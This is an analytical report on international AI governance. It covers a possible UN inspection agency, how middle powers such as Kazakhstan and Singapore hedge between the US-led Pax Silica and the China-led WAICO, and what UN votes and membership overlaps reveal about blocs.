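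The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an unequal bargain. States without nuclear weapons let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear material, and in return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise of eventual disarmament. The five recognised nuclear powers open only the civilian sites they choose to inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union could both support these rules because the rules mostly restrained other countries.

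An AI agency that checked the most capable systems would probably have to inspect the leading states themselves. Its inspectors would spend most of their time in the United States and China, which have about 90% of the computing power the Panel counted and are the states best able to refuse inspection. The American position rules out such an agency for now. China says it supports the UN's central role, but it puts so much weight on sovereignty that it is unlikely to welcome foreign inspectors in its laboratories.

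The agency could instead inspect every country except the leading states, to make sure no other country built dangerous systems. The leading states would have good reason to agree, because the agency would protect their position as well as their safety. The agency would in effect enforce the rules of a frontier club. The countries under inspection would hold nearly all the votes in the General Assembly and would want something substantial in return, most likely access to advanced models and computing power. The leading states would have to decide whether wider access undermined the purpose of the inspections.

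Inspectors would also find AI harder to measure than uranium. Enriched uranium is difficult to produce and leaves physical traces, but anyone who obtains a model's parameters can copy them. Advanced chips are a closer equivalent to uranium, since few companies make them and a large data centre is hard to hide. Even so, an inspector could not learn what the chips' operators were training by counting the chips.

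The United States and China might still accept mutual inspection if each came to fear the other's systems, or an accident, more than losing secrecy. But they could arrange that without the other 191 UN members. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion whose participants doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models. A UN agency is more likely to follow a deal between the two powers than to produce one.

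Funding would be a smaller but still awkward obstacle. The United States must pay 22% of the UN's regular budget and China about 20%. If members funded the agency in the same proportions, more than two fifths of its income would come from the states it most needed to inspect.

A global AI fund would impose less on the leading states, because it would not involve inspections. The Advisory Body recommended one, and the Group of 77 wants governments to start using the voluntary financing options the Secretary-General has since set out. Relying on voluntary money is the difficulty, since the UN already struggles to pay for what it has. In *Press Conference by Secretary-General António Guterres at United Nations Headquarters*, where Guterres presented the Panel's members, a journalist pointed out that the new bodies had to manage "within existing resources" while the UN was talking of running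 out of money by July. Guterres answered that he was sure funding would be available and that members would pay their dues.

The sums would have to be large to make much difference. A $1 billion fund divided evenly among roughly 130 developing countries would give each less than $8 million. That could pay for training, rented computing time and the adaptation of open-weight models to local languages, but not for a large data centre.

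Donors would also have to prefer the fund to their own programmes. China gets more visible credit for its training places and cooperation centres than it would for a share of a UN budget. The United States has little reason to pay for work it considers outside the UN's mandate. European governments and technology companies are more plausible donors, although companies might expect recipients to use their products. If China became the largest donor while the United States stayed out, Washington would have more reason to fear Chinese influence over UN work on AI than it does now, partly because of its own absence.

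## How do middle powers deal with both camps?

A middle power is a state with significant diplomatic or economic weight that does not lead in frontier AI. Washington and Beijing both want these states on their side, but most would rather not choose. They tend to keep their options open by buying from both, but are more careful about which agreements they sign. Kazakhstan is the only state known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO.

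### Hedging and multi-alignment

In international relations, hedging means keeping ties with rival powers to limit the damage if either fails or turns hostile. The Malaysian political scientist Cheng-Chwee Kuik used the idea in *The Essence of Hedging* (2008) to explain how Malaysia and Singapore responded to China's rise. There and in later work, he treats hedging as insurance for governments that face high stakes and cannot tell how a rivalry will end. A hedging state avoids taking sides and adopts policies that partly offset one another, such as trading more with one power while cooperating militarily with the other, so that it has a fallback.

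A state that hedges risks getting less from each power than a loyal partner would. Unless hedging is defined by some such risk, almost every state counts as a hedger. Darren Lim and Zack Cooper argued in 2015 that scholars had stretched the term too far, and that trading with China while relying on American protection was not enough to make a state a hedger. The term can be stretched in the same way when applied to AI. Takahiro Tsuchiya, a professor in Kyoto, told Business Standard that Japan is closely aligned with the United States on advanced chips but will not reject cheaper Chinese models for "lower-risk applications". Japan is probably just choosing the cheaper product. It would be hedging if it kept the Chinese models ready in case Washington cut off the American ones.

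Multi-alignment means openly joining the projects of several rival powers, issue by issue. Indian writers popularised the term to describe their country's foreign policy after the Cold War. A multi-aligned state wants the benefits of each project and has no reason to hide its memberships. This differs from hedging, in which a state prepares for trouble and may prefer to keep one of its relationships quiet, though a government can hedge and multi-align at the same time.

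A state is not hedging if it drops its fallback as soon as one power asks, or if the fallback could never replace what the state might lose. It is not multi-aligned on AI if it joins one power's AI projects but only trades with the other.

### Seven governments compared

| State | What it mainly wants | Ties with the United States and its allies | Ties with China | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
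| Kazakhstan | Investment, data centres and technology | Pax Silica, and a data-centre deal involving Nvidia | WAICO and Chinese investment | Multi-aligned |
| Indonesia | Investment and a choice of systems | Hiroshima Friends Group | WAICO | Wants to join both camps, but is in one |
| Singapore | Chips, foreign AI companies and compatible standards | Pax Silica's inner group | Bilateral cooperation, with WAICO under consideration | Hedging |
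| India | Secure minerals and a larger chip industry | Pax Silica's inner group | BRICS and the SCO, but not WAICO | Aligned with Washington on AI supply chains |
| Saudi Arabia | Computing power and models it can adapt | Nvidia chips and GPAI | A platform built on a Chinese open model | Hedging through purchases |
| Brazil | Technology and investment | GPAI | WAICO, and dealings on cloud computing, chips and minerals | Multi-aligned, mostly outside Pax Silica |
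| Kenya | Finance and training | Hiroshima Friends Group | WAICO and Chinese finance | Multi-aligned, mostly outside Pax Silica |

Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, went to Washington to join Pax Silica in June 2026 and to Shanghai to sign the WAICO agreement three weeks later. His country has much to gain from each side. Business Standard reports an investment deal worth up to $10 billion, involving Nvidia, to build a "data centre valley", and local officials put Chinese direct investment in 2025 at a record $2.8 billion. Dealing with both sides also fits Kazakhstan's long-standing "multi-vector" foreign policy, which means keeping practical relations with all the large powers.

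Kazakhstan can try to deal with both camps partly because both powers want what it sells. According to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026), the country produced about 40% of the world's mined uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors. Nuclear power can run data centres, though uranium is not used in chips. Few other middle powers can offer anything comparable. Even so, Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told Business Standard that "everyone is hedging" but that her country is in a "very precarious spot".

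Indonesia also has minerals that both powers want, especially nickel and copper. Mari Pangestu, vice chair of its National Economic Council, said that Indonesia should be able to join both camps and "choose the best system". So far it has joined only WAICO. Ali Abdullah Wibisono, an Indonesian scholar quoted in the Jakarta Post, sees Pax Silica as mainly about supply chains and WAICO as mainly about building members' skills. If he is right, Indonesia has a use for both, and joining only WAICO does not show that it prefers China.

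Singapore has the most to lose from a wrong choice. It depends on American chips and attracts American developers, including Anthropic, which is opening an office there, but China has invited it to join WAICO. On 9 September 2026, Josephine Teo, the minister responsible for digital policy, told Parliament that the decision would depend on WAICO's objectives, common interests and how well it complemented Singapore's existing ties, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore considering invitation to join China-led AI bloc*. She declined to compare WAICO directly with Pax Silica. Two months later, Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration with Pax Silica's inner group, and within days its prime minister discussed AI cooperation in healthcare and manufacturing with Chinese leaders, according to The Standard.

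*新加坡擬入中國主導AI組織 專家憂恐引美國科技制裁報復* (2026), a summary of wire reports on the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞, cites two Singapore-based academics on the attraction of WAICO. Chong Ja Ian thinks membership could give Singapore more say over AI standards, provided that WAICO works independently and does something substantial. Miguel Alberto Gomez expects membership to bring technology that Singapore cannot develop itself and to reduce its reliance on the United States. This is the kind of insurance argument Kuik describes. But membership could limit Singapore's dealings with partners closer to Washington, and some analysts fear American technology sanctions.

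India appears to hedge the least. Washington left it out of Pax Silica at first, mainly because India lacked processing capacity and expertise, according to The Indian Express' *India enters Pax Silica*. The American ambassador announced an invitation about a month later, while the two countries were still in a trade dispute. India shares the coalition's worry about China. It distrusts Chinese telecommunications companies, and China makes about 94% of the world's permanent magnets, according to Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration*. The Week suggests that security concerns also kept India out of WAICO. India still works with China in BRICS and the SCO, so it remains multi-aligned except on AI supply chains.

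Saudi Arabia does nearly the opposite. It appears to have joined neither Pax Silica nor WAICO but buys from both sides, which a study of memberships alone would miss. Business Standard reports that the Saudi AI company Humain unveiled a platform in September 2026 built on a Chinese company's open model, and that the kingdom has a deal with Nvidia for advanced chips.

Brazil and Kenya have signed the WAICO agreement while keeping a place in older Western-led groups. Kenya's benefit from Chinese ties is fairly visible, since AidData counts it among the top recipients of Chinese finance for AI-related projects. Zambia, Senegal and Cameroon, which also signed the agreement, are among the top recipients too. Nigeria and Ghana are also on the list, though neither is a known signatory. Brazil's motives are harder to judge, since it is unclear what WAICO would add to its existing dealings with China.

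Southeast Asian governments have split between the two camps, and Teo pointed out that ASEAN has no common position. Seven of ASEAN's 11 members have signed the WAICO agreement, Singapore and the Philippines have joined Pax Silica, and none is known to have joined both. The Business Times' *What the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization means for businesses* attributes these choices to each country's development needs and existing technology partners. That is plausible, although Chinese lobbying may also have influenced them. The Straits Times cited a South China Morning Post report that Chinese officials had offered ASEAN governments "exclusive privileges" for backing the framework. China has not published any such privileges, and Xi has promised application centres with ASEAN as a whole, according to Prokerala's *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics*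 (2026).

### Why models are easier to mix than chips

*WAICO confronts Pax Silica*, a newspaper essay (Shkurti Özdemir, 2026), argues that the two bodies recruit from "different levels of the same supply chain" and that states manage their dependence at each level separately. AI Central's blog post *Tug-of-War* similarly argues that a state can join both without formal contradiction, because Pax Silica deals with minerals, energy and chips while WAICO deals with governance and training. The separation is not complete, since Pax Silica's texts also cover AI models and favour light regulation, but it helps explain why a government might buy from one camp at one level and from the other at the next.

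| Layer | Main constraint | How easily a state can deal with both camps |
|---|---|---|
| Minerals | China does most of the refining | Easily if the state sells raw minerals, less easily if it needs refined ones |
| Chips | A few suppliers, under government licences | With difficulty |
| Cloud services | Moving data and software is slow and costly | Possible, especially for new projects |
| Models | The best ones are often closed | Fairly easily where open-weight models are good enough |
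| Rules | Texts may contradict one another | Easily while they are voluntary |

A government can download a Chinese open-weight model, run it beside an American one and compare the results on its own documents. Switching takes some testing and new instructions for the software that uses the model, but no construction. Copying a model does not reduce the supply for anyone else. Chips, by contrast, are expensive, wear out and come from few factories, and software written for Nvidia's chips usually needs adapting before it runs well on Huawei's. A state that wanted a second supplier's chips as a full backup would have to build and power much of its data centre twice.

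The supplier's government also has more control over chips than over open-weight models. The United States limits the renting of computing power to Chinese companies, so a data centre's choice of chip can restrict which customers it may serve. The developer of an open-weight model has little practical control over who uses a downloaded copy.

AI Central describes how quickly users can change models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order lasted about 18 days, and during that time one American start-up, Lindy, moved all its traffic to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. On OpenRouter, a service that lets customers send requests to many models, Chinese models' weekly share of use by American companies rose from about 11% before February to over 30%, with a peak of 46%.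 The order cannot explain the whole rise, because the comparison starts months earlier and the Chinese models cost 60% to 90% less. OpenRouter's customers also chose a service that makes switching easy. A ministry with sensitive data and long contracts would switch models more slowly, though still much faster than it could replace its chips.

Some middle powers deal with both camps as mineral suppliers. Kazakhstan can sell to American and Chinese buyers, and it has its own plants for processing uranium, beryllium and other metals. Most mining countries have less freedom because China is the leading refiner of 19 of the 20 strategic minerals tracked by the International Energy Agency, with an average share of about 70%, according to The Standard. A country that wants to supply an American partner but sends its ore to China for refining still depends on both powers.

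### What Washington charges for hedging

In August 2026 Reuters obtained an undated State Department draft letter to the 35 countries and regions that had signed the joint statement on AI at Pax Silica's June summit. Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China* quotes the draft as warning that Pax Silica is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own" and that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". According to IBTimes UK's *US Tells 35 Allies To Choose Sides*, the draft also calls signing the Pax Silica Declaration "a commitment", although the signatories had agreed that the text was non-binding.

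The State Department had not publicly adopted this position by 21 August, according to The Times of Central Asia. In October it did so in substance, telling reporters that countries "can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica while substantively engaging in" initiatives with a competing vision for AI. Under either version, Kazakhstan could argue that WAICO imposes no duties that conflict with Pax Silica's, or that its own membership is not very active. The second argument would be harder to maintain if WAICO held its first meeting in Astana, which President Tokayev has offered to host, according to The Times of Central Asia.

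The threat of exclusion matters only to a state that values its membership and believes it could be expelled. Suppose Pax Silica is worth 10 to a government and WAICO is worth 2. The government should keep both as long as it puts the chance of expulsion from Pax Silica below 20%, because at 20% the expected loss is 2, which is all that WAICO is worth. If Pax Silica were worth only 4, the government could accept a risk of up to 50%. Pax Silica has produced few tangible benefits so far, which weakens the threat. But expelling Kazakhstan would probably raise every other member's estimate of the risk, so even one expulsion could change several governments' choices.

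No state appears to have left or been expelled from either body by late November 2026, when The Standard still described Kazakhstan as belonging to both. Kazakhstan did not sign the San Francisco Declaration, but neither did about 15 other members of Pax Silica, so its absence does not look like a punishment. Singapore signed while still considering an invitation to join WAICO, which suggests that considering it did not exclude Singapore from the inner group. The new chip licences also do not look like a penalty for joining WAICO, because they apply not only to three of its signatories but also to Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, and Thailand, which has joined neither body. The Commerce Department's stated concern about diverted chips fits all five countries.

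The US government could also punish a partner less visibly, by delaying export licences for advanced chips. Kazakhstan and Saudi Arabia have long been in country groups for which American suppliers need these licences. Officials could delay them without expelling anyone or giving a reason, and outsiders might never know. For a government building a large data centre, such a delay is a more serious threat than losing a seat in Pax Silica.

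The warning may have discouraged countries from joining WAICO. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the membership at 38 on 19 August, five days after the Reuters report, and China's foreign ministry gave the same number in November. So WAICO gained nine members in its first five weeks and apparently none in the next eleven or so. But the most willing governments would have signed first anyway, so the pause is weak evidence that the warning worked.

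Beijing has made no comparable public threat to WAICO members that join Pax Silica. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told Business Standard that China has to court other countries to build a coalition, while the United States already has a strong network of allies. This gives what he calls "swing countries" more leverage. China could still make it harder for other countries to side with Washington. Its suspension of export controls on rare earths and battery materials lasts only until 10 January 2027, Hindustan Times reports.

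### Coalitions of middle powers

Middle powers could also work with one another. On 21 September 2026 Singapore, the EU and 19 other countries issued a joint declaration on frontier AI, which Finland's president and Norway's prime minister had initiated. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that the declaration calls on UN members to explore creating an international institution that would set standards, make verification possible, and bring governments together when AI systems passed certain capability thresholds. Neither the United States nor China took part, and Singapore was the only Asian signatory.

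The declaration, which António Guterres welcomed, gives these governments a common position that neither leading power wrote, but it does not give them anything to verify. The most capable systems are in American and Chinese laboratories, and an institution without access to them could do little more than study what the developers chose to publish. The signatories could put some conditions on selling AI in their own markets, which gives the EU real influence but Singapore much less.

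Some middle powers also control technology the leading powers need. The Netherlands has ASML's lithography machines, Japan supplies other chipmaking equipment and materials, and South Korea leads in advanced memory. Together they could seriously disrupt American chip production, at least for a time. But all three are members of Pax Silica, and Japan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence. They are much more likely to use this leverage quietly to get better terms within the American camp than to form their own.

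Regional organisations offer a less confrontational way to cooperate. In *Pragmatic pluralism*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) studied 327 official AI documents published between 2015 and 2024 by four forums: 72 from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), 85 from ASEAN, 99 from the African Union and 71 from the G20. They used a large language model to help label the themes in each document, then checked the quotations by hand and developed the themes further. They then used network analysis to map which themes appeared together.

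Turobov and colleagues found the same ten main themes in all four forums they studied, including skills, work, gender equality, climate and international cooperation. The forums often propose different tools for the same problem. To reduce bias in AI systems, APEC favours controlled trials, ASEAN wants safeguards before use, the African Union aims to narrow social inequalities and the G20 asks for more representative training data. The researchers call this "functional equivalence" and conclude that governments can make their systems work together without adopting identical rules. They also say ASEAN practises multi-alignment by engaging with American, Chinese and Indian initiatives at the same time.

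The study is good evidence that these governments describe their problems in similar terms. It is weaker evidence for functional equivalence, because official documents show what governments intend, not whether a trial in one country reduces bias as much as a safeguard in another. The sample is also less independent of the great powers than the phrase "beyond great power competition" in the study's title implies, since 143 of the documents came from APEC and the G20, and the United States and China belong to both. The documents stop in 2024, before Pax Silica and WAICO existed, so they cannot show how ASEAN's multi-alignment holds up when Washington asks for a choice. Memberships since then suggest that ASEAN has ties with both camps mostly because its members have joined different ones.

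All these strategies face a more basic objection. Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argue that access to advanced AI for countries such as the United Kingdom and Germany "depends on the whims of policymakers in Washington and Beijing". The June order to Anthropic supports their argument, since it cut off users in allied countries as well as rival ones. Having a second supplier protects a government against losing the first only as far as the second can replace it. A ministry that uses AI to translate documents can switch to a Chinese open-weight model with little loss, but an agency that needs the most capable model to defend its networks against other advanced models may have no adequate replacement.

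France is trying to provide an alternative to both camps' models. Business Standard reports that the latest model from Mistral, a French developer, outperforms some advanced Chinese models, which would give other middle powers a fallback. But Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, doubts that any country besides the United States and China can build the very largest models. Mistral also relies on Nvidia's chips, so even a European alternative would leave middle powers dependent on Washington.

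## What do signatures, co-sponsorships and votes reveal about blocs?

Public records give some support to the idea of two AI camps, but mainly where governments choose which body to join. Pax Silica and WAICO share fewer members than expected by chance. When the same governments vote on AI at the UN, they tend to divide along other lines, such as whether they have nuclear weapons or how they regard Russia. The records are easy to misread because some signatures, co-sponsorships and votes require almost nothing of a government.

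### What each act costs a government

An act is evidence of a government's preferences only if a government with different preferences would have been less likely to do it. Co-sponsoring a UN resolution, which means adding a state's name to the draft before its adoption, is weak evidence by this standard because it creates no legal duty and a diplomat in New York can arrange it quickly. More than 120 states co-sponsored the American AI resolution of March 2024, and more than 140 co-sponsored the Chinese one that July. The UN has 193 members, so at least 67 states (120 + 140 − 193) co-sponsored both.

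Co-sponsorship is more informative when few states do it. In November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on AI that only Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua had co-sponsored. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН: Россия добилась принятия резолюции по ИИ* (2026) reports that 79 states voted for it. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, reports that Austria and 30 co-sponsors put forward a 2025 resolution on such weapons that won 156 votes. In both cases most states that voted in favour had not co-sponsored the text.

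The short list of co-sponsors for Russia's draft is also evidence against Basu's prediction that WAICO will act as a caucus at the UN, though it is weak evidence because WAICO is new. Russia belongs to WAICO, but only two other known members, Belarus and Nicaragua, co-sponsored the draft. China voted for it but did not co-sponsor it. A working caucus would probably have produced a longer list.

A recorded vote is a slightly bigger political commitment than co-sponsorship, because a government that votes against its partners does so in public. Signing a declaration is also a small commitment, though a leader who signs at a summit attracts more attention than a diplomat who adds a name to a draft. Signing a treaty is a bigger commitment, and ratifying it is bigger still.

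As an invented example, suppose half of all governments lean towards China on AI. If 90% of those governments and 80% of the others would co-sponsor a Chinese draft, a co-sponsorship raises the probability that a state leans towards China from 50% to only 53%. Now suppose that 30% of the governments that lean towards China and 5% of the others would ratify a Chinese-led treaty. Ratification then raises the probability from 50% to 86%. Failure to ratify lowers it from 50% to only 42%, because most of the governments that lean towards China would not have ratified either.

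Very few governments have ratified or otherwise approved the AI agreements they signed. About 5% of signatories have completed domestic approval of the WAICO agreement, and about 5% have ratified the Council of Europe convention, but WAICO reached that level in four months, while the convention took more than a year and a half. The difference is partly due to domestic procedures, since Russia approved the WAICO agreement by decree.

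Financial contributions would be even better evidence of commitment, but they need to be judged relative to each country's wealth. A small contribution from Lesotho could represent more commitment than a large one from Brazil. So far there is little to compare, because Pax Silica's declaration contains no request for money and no public source lists WAICO members' contributions.

### Who endorsed the summit and military texts

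All the texts in the table are voluntary except the Council of Europe convention. Three come from a series of summits on military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023. According to the UN disarmament office's page *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, the General Assembly took up military AI only in 2024. Governments had previously discussed it in smaller groups outside the UN.

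| Text | Supporters | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 countries | No | Yes |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | 86 countries | Yes | Yes |
| Military AI text, The Hague, 2023 | About 60 countries | Yes | Yes |
| Military AI text, Seoul, 2024 | About 60 countries | Yes | No |
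| Military AI text, A Coruña, 2026 | 35 countries | No | No |
| Council of Europe convention, signed from 2024 | 20 states and the EU | Yes | No |

The United States and China made the same choice on four of these eight texts and differed on the other four. Nawar sees the world moving towards three regulatory blocs, led by Europe, the United States and the Global South. The table gives little support to that idea, because the two leading powers appear together too often and the supporters of each text overlap heavily.

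Some of the variation comes from changes of government. The United States endorsed Bletchley and both Seoul texts under President Biden, then refused the Paris statement three weeks after President Trump took office. But the Trump administration endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, so the texts' content evidently mattered too.

A missing name can also mean several things besides refusal. Most countries had no chance to sign at Bletchley because the British government had not invited them. A government may also need more time before it signs. The UAE attended the December 2025 launch of the Pax Silica coalition without signing, according to the South Korean broadcaster KBS World's *Pax Silica* (2025), but signed a month later.

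### How states have voted on AI at the UN

The Assembly adopted its main texts on civilian AI without a vote, so the recorded votes mostly concern weapons. The table's last column shows how many of the UN's 193 members neither voted nor abstained.

| Subject | Date and body | For | Against | Abstained | No vote recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI | November 2024, First Committee | 165 | 2 | 6 | 20 |
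| Autonomous weapons | Autumn 2025, First Committee | 156 | 5 | 8 | 24 |
| Military AI | December 2025, General Assembly | 167 | 5 | 5 | 16 |
| AI in nuclear command systems | December 2025, General Assembly | 118 | 9 | 44 | 22 |
| Members of the Scientific Panel | February 2026, General Assembly | 117 | 2 | 2 | 72 |
| Russian draft on the Panel and Dialogue | November 2026, Second Committee | 79 | 57 | 42 or 47 | 15 or 10 |

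The last row gives two figures for abstentions because the sources differ. Russian reports give 42, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing a UN press release, gives 47. Support for the resolution on autonomous weapons rose from 156 states in 2025 to 163 in autumn 2026, going by the headline of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

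The votes on military AI do not line up with the later blocs. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the ten states that opposed or abstained on the 2025 resolution. Three of them (the United States, Israel and Argentina) are now in Pax Silica, and four (Russia, Belarus, Iran and Nicaragua) are in WAICO. The other three, Burundi, North Korea and Saudi Arabia, are not known to belong to either.

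The vote on nuclear command systems fits the older division over nuclear weapons better than it fits AI governance blocs. The resolution demanded that humans keep control over these systems, including any that use AI. Of the nine states that voted against, six have nuclear weapons or almost certainly do: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea. These six had a direct reason to resist rules on their own arsenals, whatever they thought of AI governance in general.

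The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States voted for the first UN resolution on military AI in 2024 and against the second in 2025, saying that the second risked leading to a regime of "centralized control over a critical technology". The change of president is the obvious cause, but the resolution had also changed. The 2024 text mainly asked for a report, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The 2025 text arranged meetings in Geneva, which a government worried about new institutions might have seen as a step further.

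A vote in favour of a resolution can also hide an objection to part of it. India voted for the 2025 text on military AI but abstained on two of its paragraphs. India's Permanent Mission to the UN explained in *India's Explanations of Vote* (2025) that India abstained because it rejects human rights obligations in armed conflict, though it accepts that humanitarian law applies there. The total of 167 votes in favour does not distinguish India from governments that supported every line.

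Decisions made by consensus reveal less about blocs than votes do. In November 2026, 128 parties to the UN convention on inhumane weapons agreed to work towards an accord on autonomous weapons by 2028. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 of them wanted a binding treaty, while the United States, Russia, Israel and others opposed binding commitments. The text leaves open whether the accord will be binding, so all 128 could accept it.

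At the August 2025 meeting where it let the Scientific Panel through, the United States cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Since it was willing to cast the only no vote, it probably let the Panel through because it objected to the Panel less then than it did six months later, when it demanded a vote on the Panel's members.

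That February vote was 117 to 2, but 117 is only 61% of UN members. The 72 states with no recorded vote didn't necessarily object. Some small missions cannot cover every meeting, and a state that falls far enough behind on its UN dues can lose its vote. Delegations also make mistakes. After a UN vote in autumn 2025 on a subject other than AI, Micronesia, Nepal and Serbia said they had meant to vote in favour.

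Of the states now in Pax Silica, only Paraguay voted with the United States on the Panel, and it joined the coalition four months after the vote. AP (2026) reports that the US delegate, Lauren Lovelace, promised to support "like-minded nations" and refused to give authority to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. Most of the states now in Pax Silica apparently did not see the Panel as such a body.

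### The November vote on the Russian draft

The closest thing to an East–West split on civilian AI came in the Assembly's economic committee in late November 2026. The Russian draft's title offers support for the work of the Panel and the Dialogue (72news.ru, 2026). Vedomosti (2026) reports that the draft warns against a few companies and states monopolising AI and leaves out military uses. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

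The United States and the EU both objected to the draft. Their reasons must have differed somewhat, because in February the EU welcomed the Panel while the United States voted against its members. The EU may have disliked parts of the wording, or seen no need for Russia to lead on a body that already existed. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, accused the opponents of trying to postpone important decisions, but that hardly fits the EU, which had backed the Panel from the start.

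The supporters were mixed too. Nakanune.ru (2026) lists Brazil, Egypt, India, Iran, Qatar and China among them. India and Qatar had signed the San Francisco Declaration with Pax Silica's inner group nine days earlier. The Group of 77 has 134 members, so at least 55 of them did not vote for a draft that promised developing countries better access to technology.

The sponsor may explain more of this result than the subject does. Russia's 2019 resolution to open talks on a cybercrime treaty passed by 79 votes to 60, and the AI draft also received 79 votes in favour, with 57 against. Particle News' *UN General Assembly Adopts Russian-Drafted Anti-Nazism Resolution* reports that a Russian text unrelated to technology drew 51 votes against, including those of the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France and Japan. The press accounts of the AI vote don't name all 57 opponents, so the similar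 numbers of opponents could be partly a coincidence. But many Western governments seem to oppose Russian drafts on almost any subject, so the November vote is rather weak evidence of a separate division over AI.

### Testing the overlap between Pax Silica and WAICO

Membership lists allow a more direct test. If governments chose the two bodies independently of each other, and every state was equally likely to join each, the expected number of shared members would be

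37 × 26 / 193 = 4.98.

The 37 are the named WAICO members on SESEC's list, and the 26 are the states that have signed the Pax Silica Declaration. The EU has also signed, but the calculation excludes it because it is not a UN member. If the press totals of 26 already include the EU, the number of states falls to 25 and the expected overlap to 4.8.

Only Kazakhstan is on both lists. Under the same assumptions, an overlap of one state or none would occur by chance about 2% of the time, or about 3% if 25 Pax Silica states are counted.

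If WAICO's unnamed 38th signatory has also joined Pax Silica, the overlap between the two groups is two states, and an overlap that small would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The unnamed signatory is not Singapore, because WAICO already had 38 signatories on 19 August and The Straits Times reported on 9 September that Singapore was still considering its invitation.

The assumption that every state was equally likely to join each body is false. Germany was never likely to join WAICO, and Pax Silica, which aims to reduce dependence on China, was never going to invite it. One way to allow for this is to remove the 29 countries in the UN's Western European and Others Group, which includes the United States, Israel and Australia. The group contains 12 of the Pax Silica states and no WAICO members. The table repeats the calculation without that group, then for the 11 members of ASEAN. The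 last row compares WAICO with the 57 countries on the Hiroshima Friends list of October 2025.

| Comparison with WAICO | States in the pool | WAICO members | Members of the other group | Expected overlap | Actual overlap | Chance of an overlap this low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica, all UN members | 193 | 37 | 26 | 5.0 | 1 | 2% |
| Pax Silica, without the Western group | 164 | 37 | 14 | 3.2 | 1 | 13% |
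| Pax Silica, ASEAN only | 11 | 7 | 2 | 1.3 | 0 | 11% |
| Hiroshima Friends, all UN members | 193 | 37 | 57 | 10.9 | 8 | 17% |

Without the Western group, the evidence for sorting becomes much weaker. The overlap is still lower than expected, but an overlap this low would occur by chance about one time in eight. Much of the apparent division between the two bodies therefore reflects an older one between the United States' rich allies and everyone else. The Hiroshima Friends, which gave up nothing by supporting the G7's principles, overlap with WAICO almost as much as expected by chance.

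The test also treats signing WAICO's treaty and signing Pax Silica's non-binding declaration as equal acts.

Even strong evidence of sorting would not show what caused it. The American warning against joining both bodies is an obvious possible cause, but it came too late to explain most of the pattern. Every dated signature on either list is from 31 July or earlier, and the press first reported the draft warning in mid-August. Washington may have pressed governments privately before then, and Chinese officials reportedly lobbied ASEAN governments before WAICO's launch. States also join Pax Silica by invitation, so a state's absence may reflect American preferences much more than its own. A poor country that wanted training and had few minerals or chip factories might also have joined only WAICO without meaning to take sides.

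Members of the two blocs can have a good deal of contact even when few countries belong to both. The Standard, which likens the two bodies to NATO and the Warsaw Pact, also reports that Australia agreed to an AI dialogue with China days after signing the San Francisco Declaration. The United States was also preparing for talks with China on AI safety that week. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that the two governments wanted ways to warn each other of safety problems and to share methods of testing advanced systems.

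### Separating AI from older alignments

*Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* (Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten, 2017) sets out a standard way for political scientists to measure how governments line up at the UN. It uses General Assembly votes to give each state an "ideal point" for each year, a position on a single scale that mostly reflects how far the government supports the American-led liberal order. States that vote alike on divisive resolutions end up close together.

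A simplified version of the model, without abstentions, is

probability that state *i* votes yes on resolution *j* = Φ(*βⱼθᵢ* − *cⱼ*).

Here *θ* is the state's position on the scale, *β* measures how sharply the resolution divides states along it, and *c* is how hard the resolution is to support. Φ converts the result into the probability of a yes vote. If *c* is 0 and *β* is 2, states at +1 and −1 vote yes with probabilities of 98% and 2%, so their votes reveal a lot about their positions. If *β* is 0.1, the probabilities are 54% and 46%, and the votes reveal almost nothing. The full model treats abstention as a position between yes and no.

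A state's voting record can change because its position has changed or because the Assembly is voting on different things. Bailey and colleagues separate the two by using resolutions that return year after year with essentially the same content. If a state changes its vote on one of these, they attribute the change to a shift in its position. The two resolutions on military AI would be an imperfect pair for this purpose because the second added meetings, so part of the American shift could be a response to the new text.

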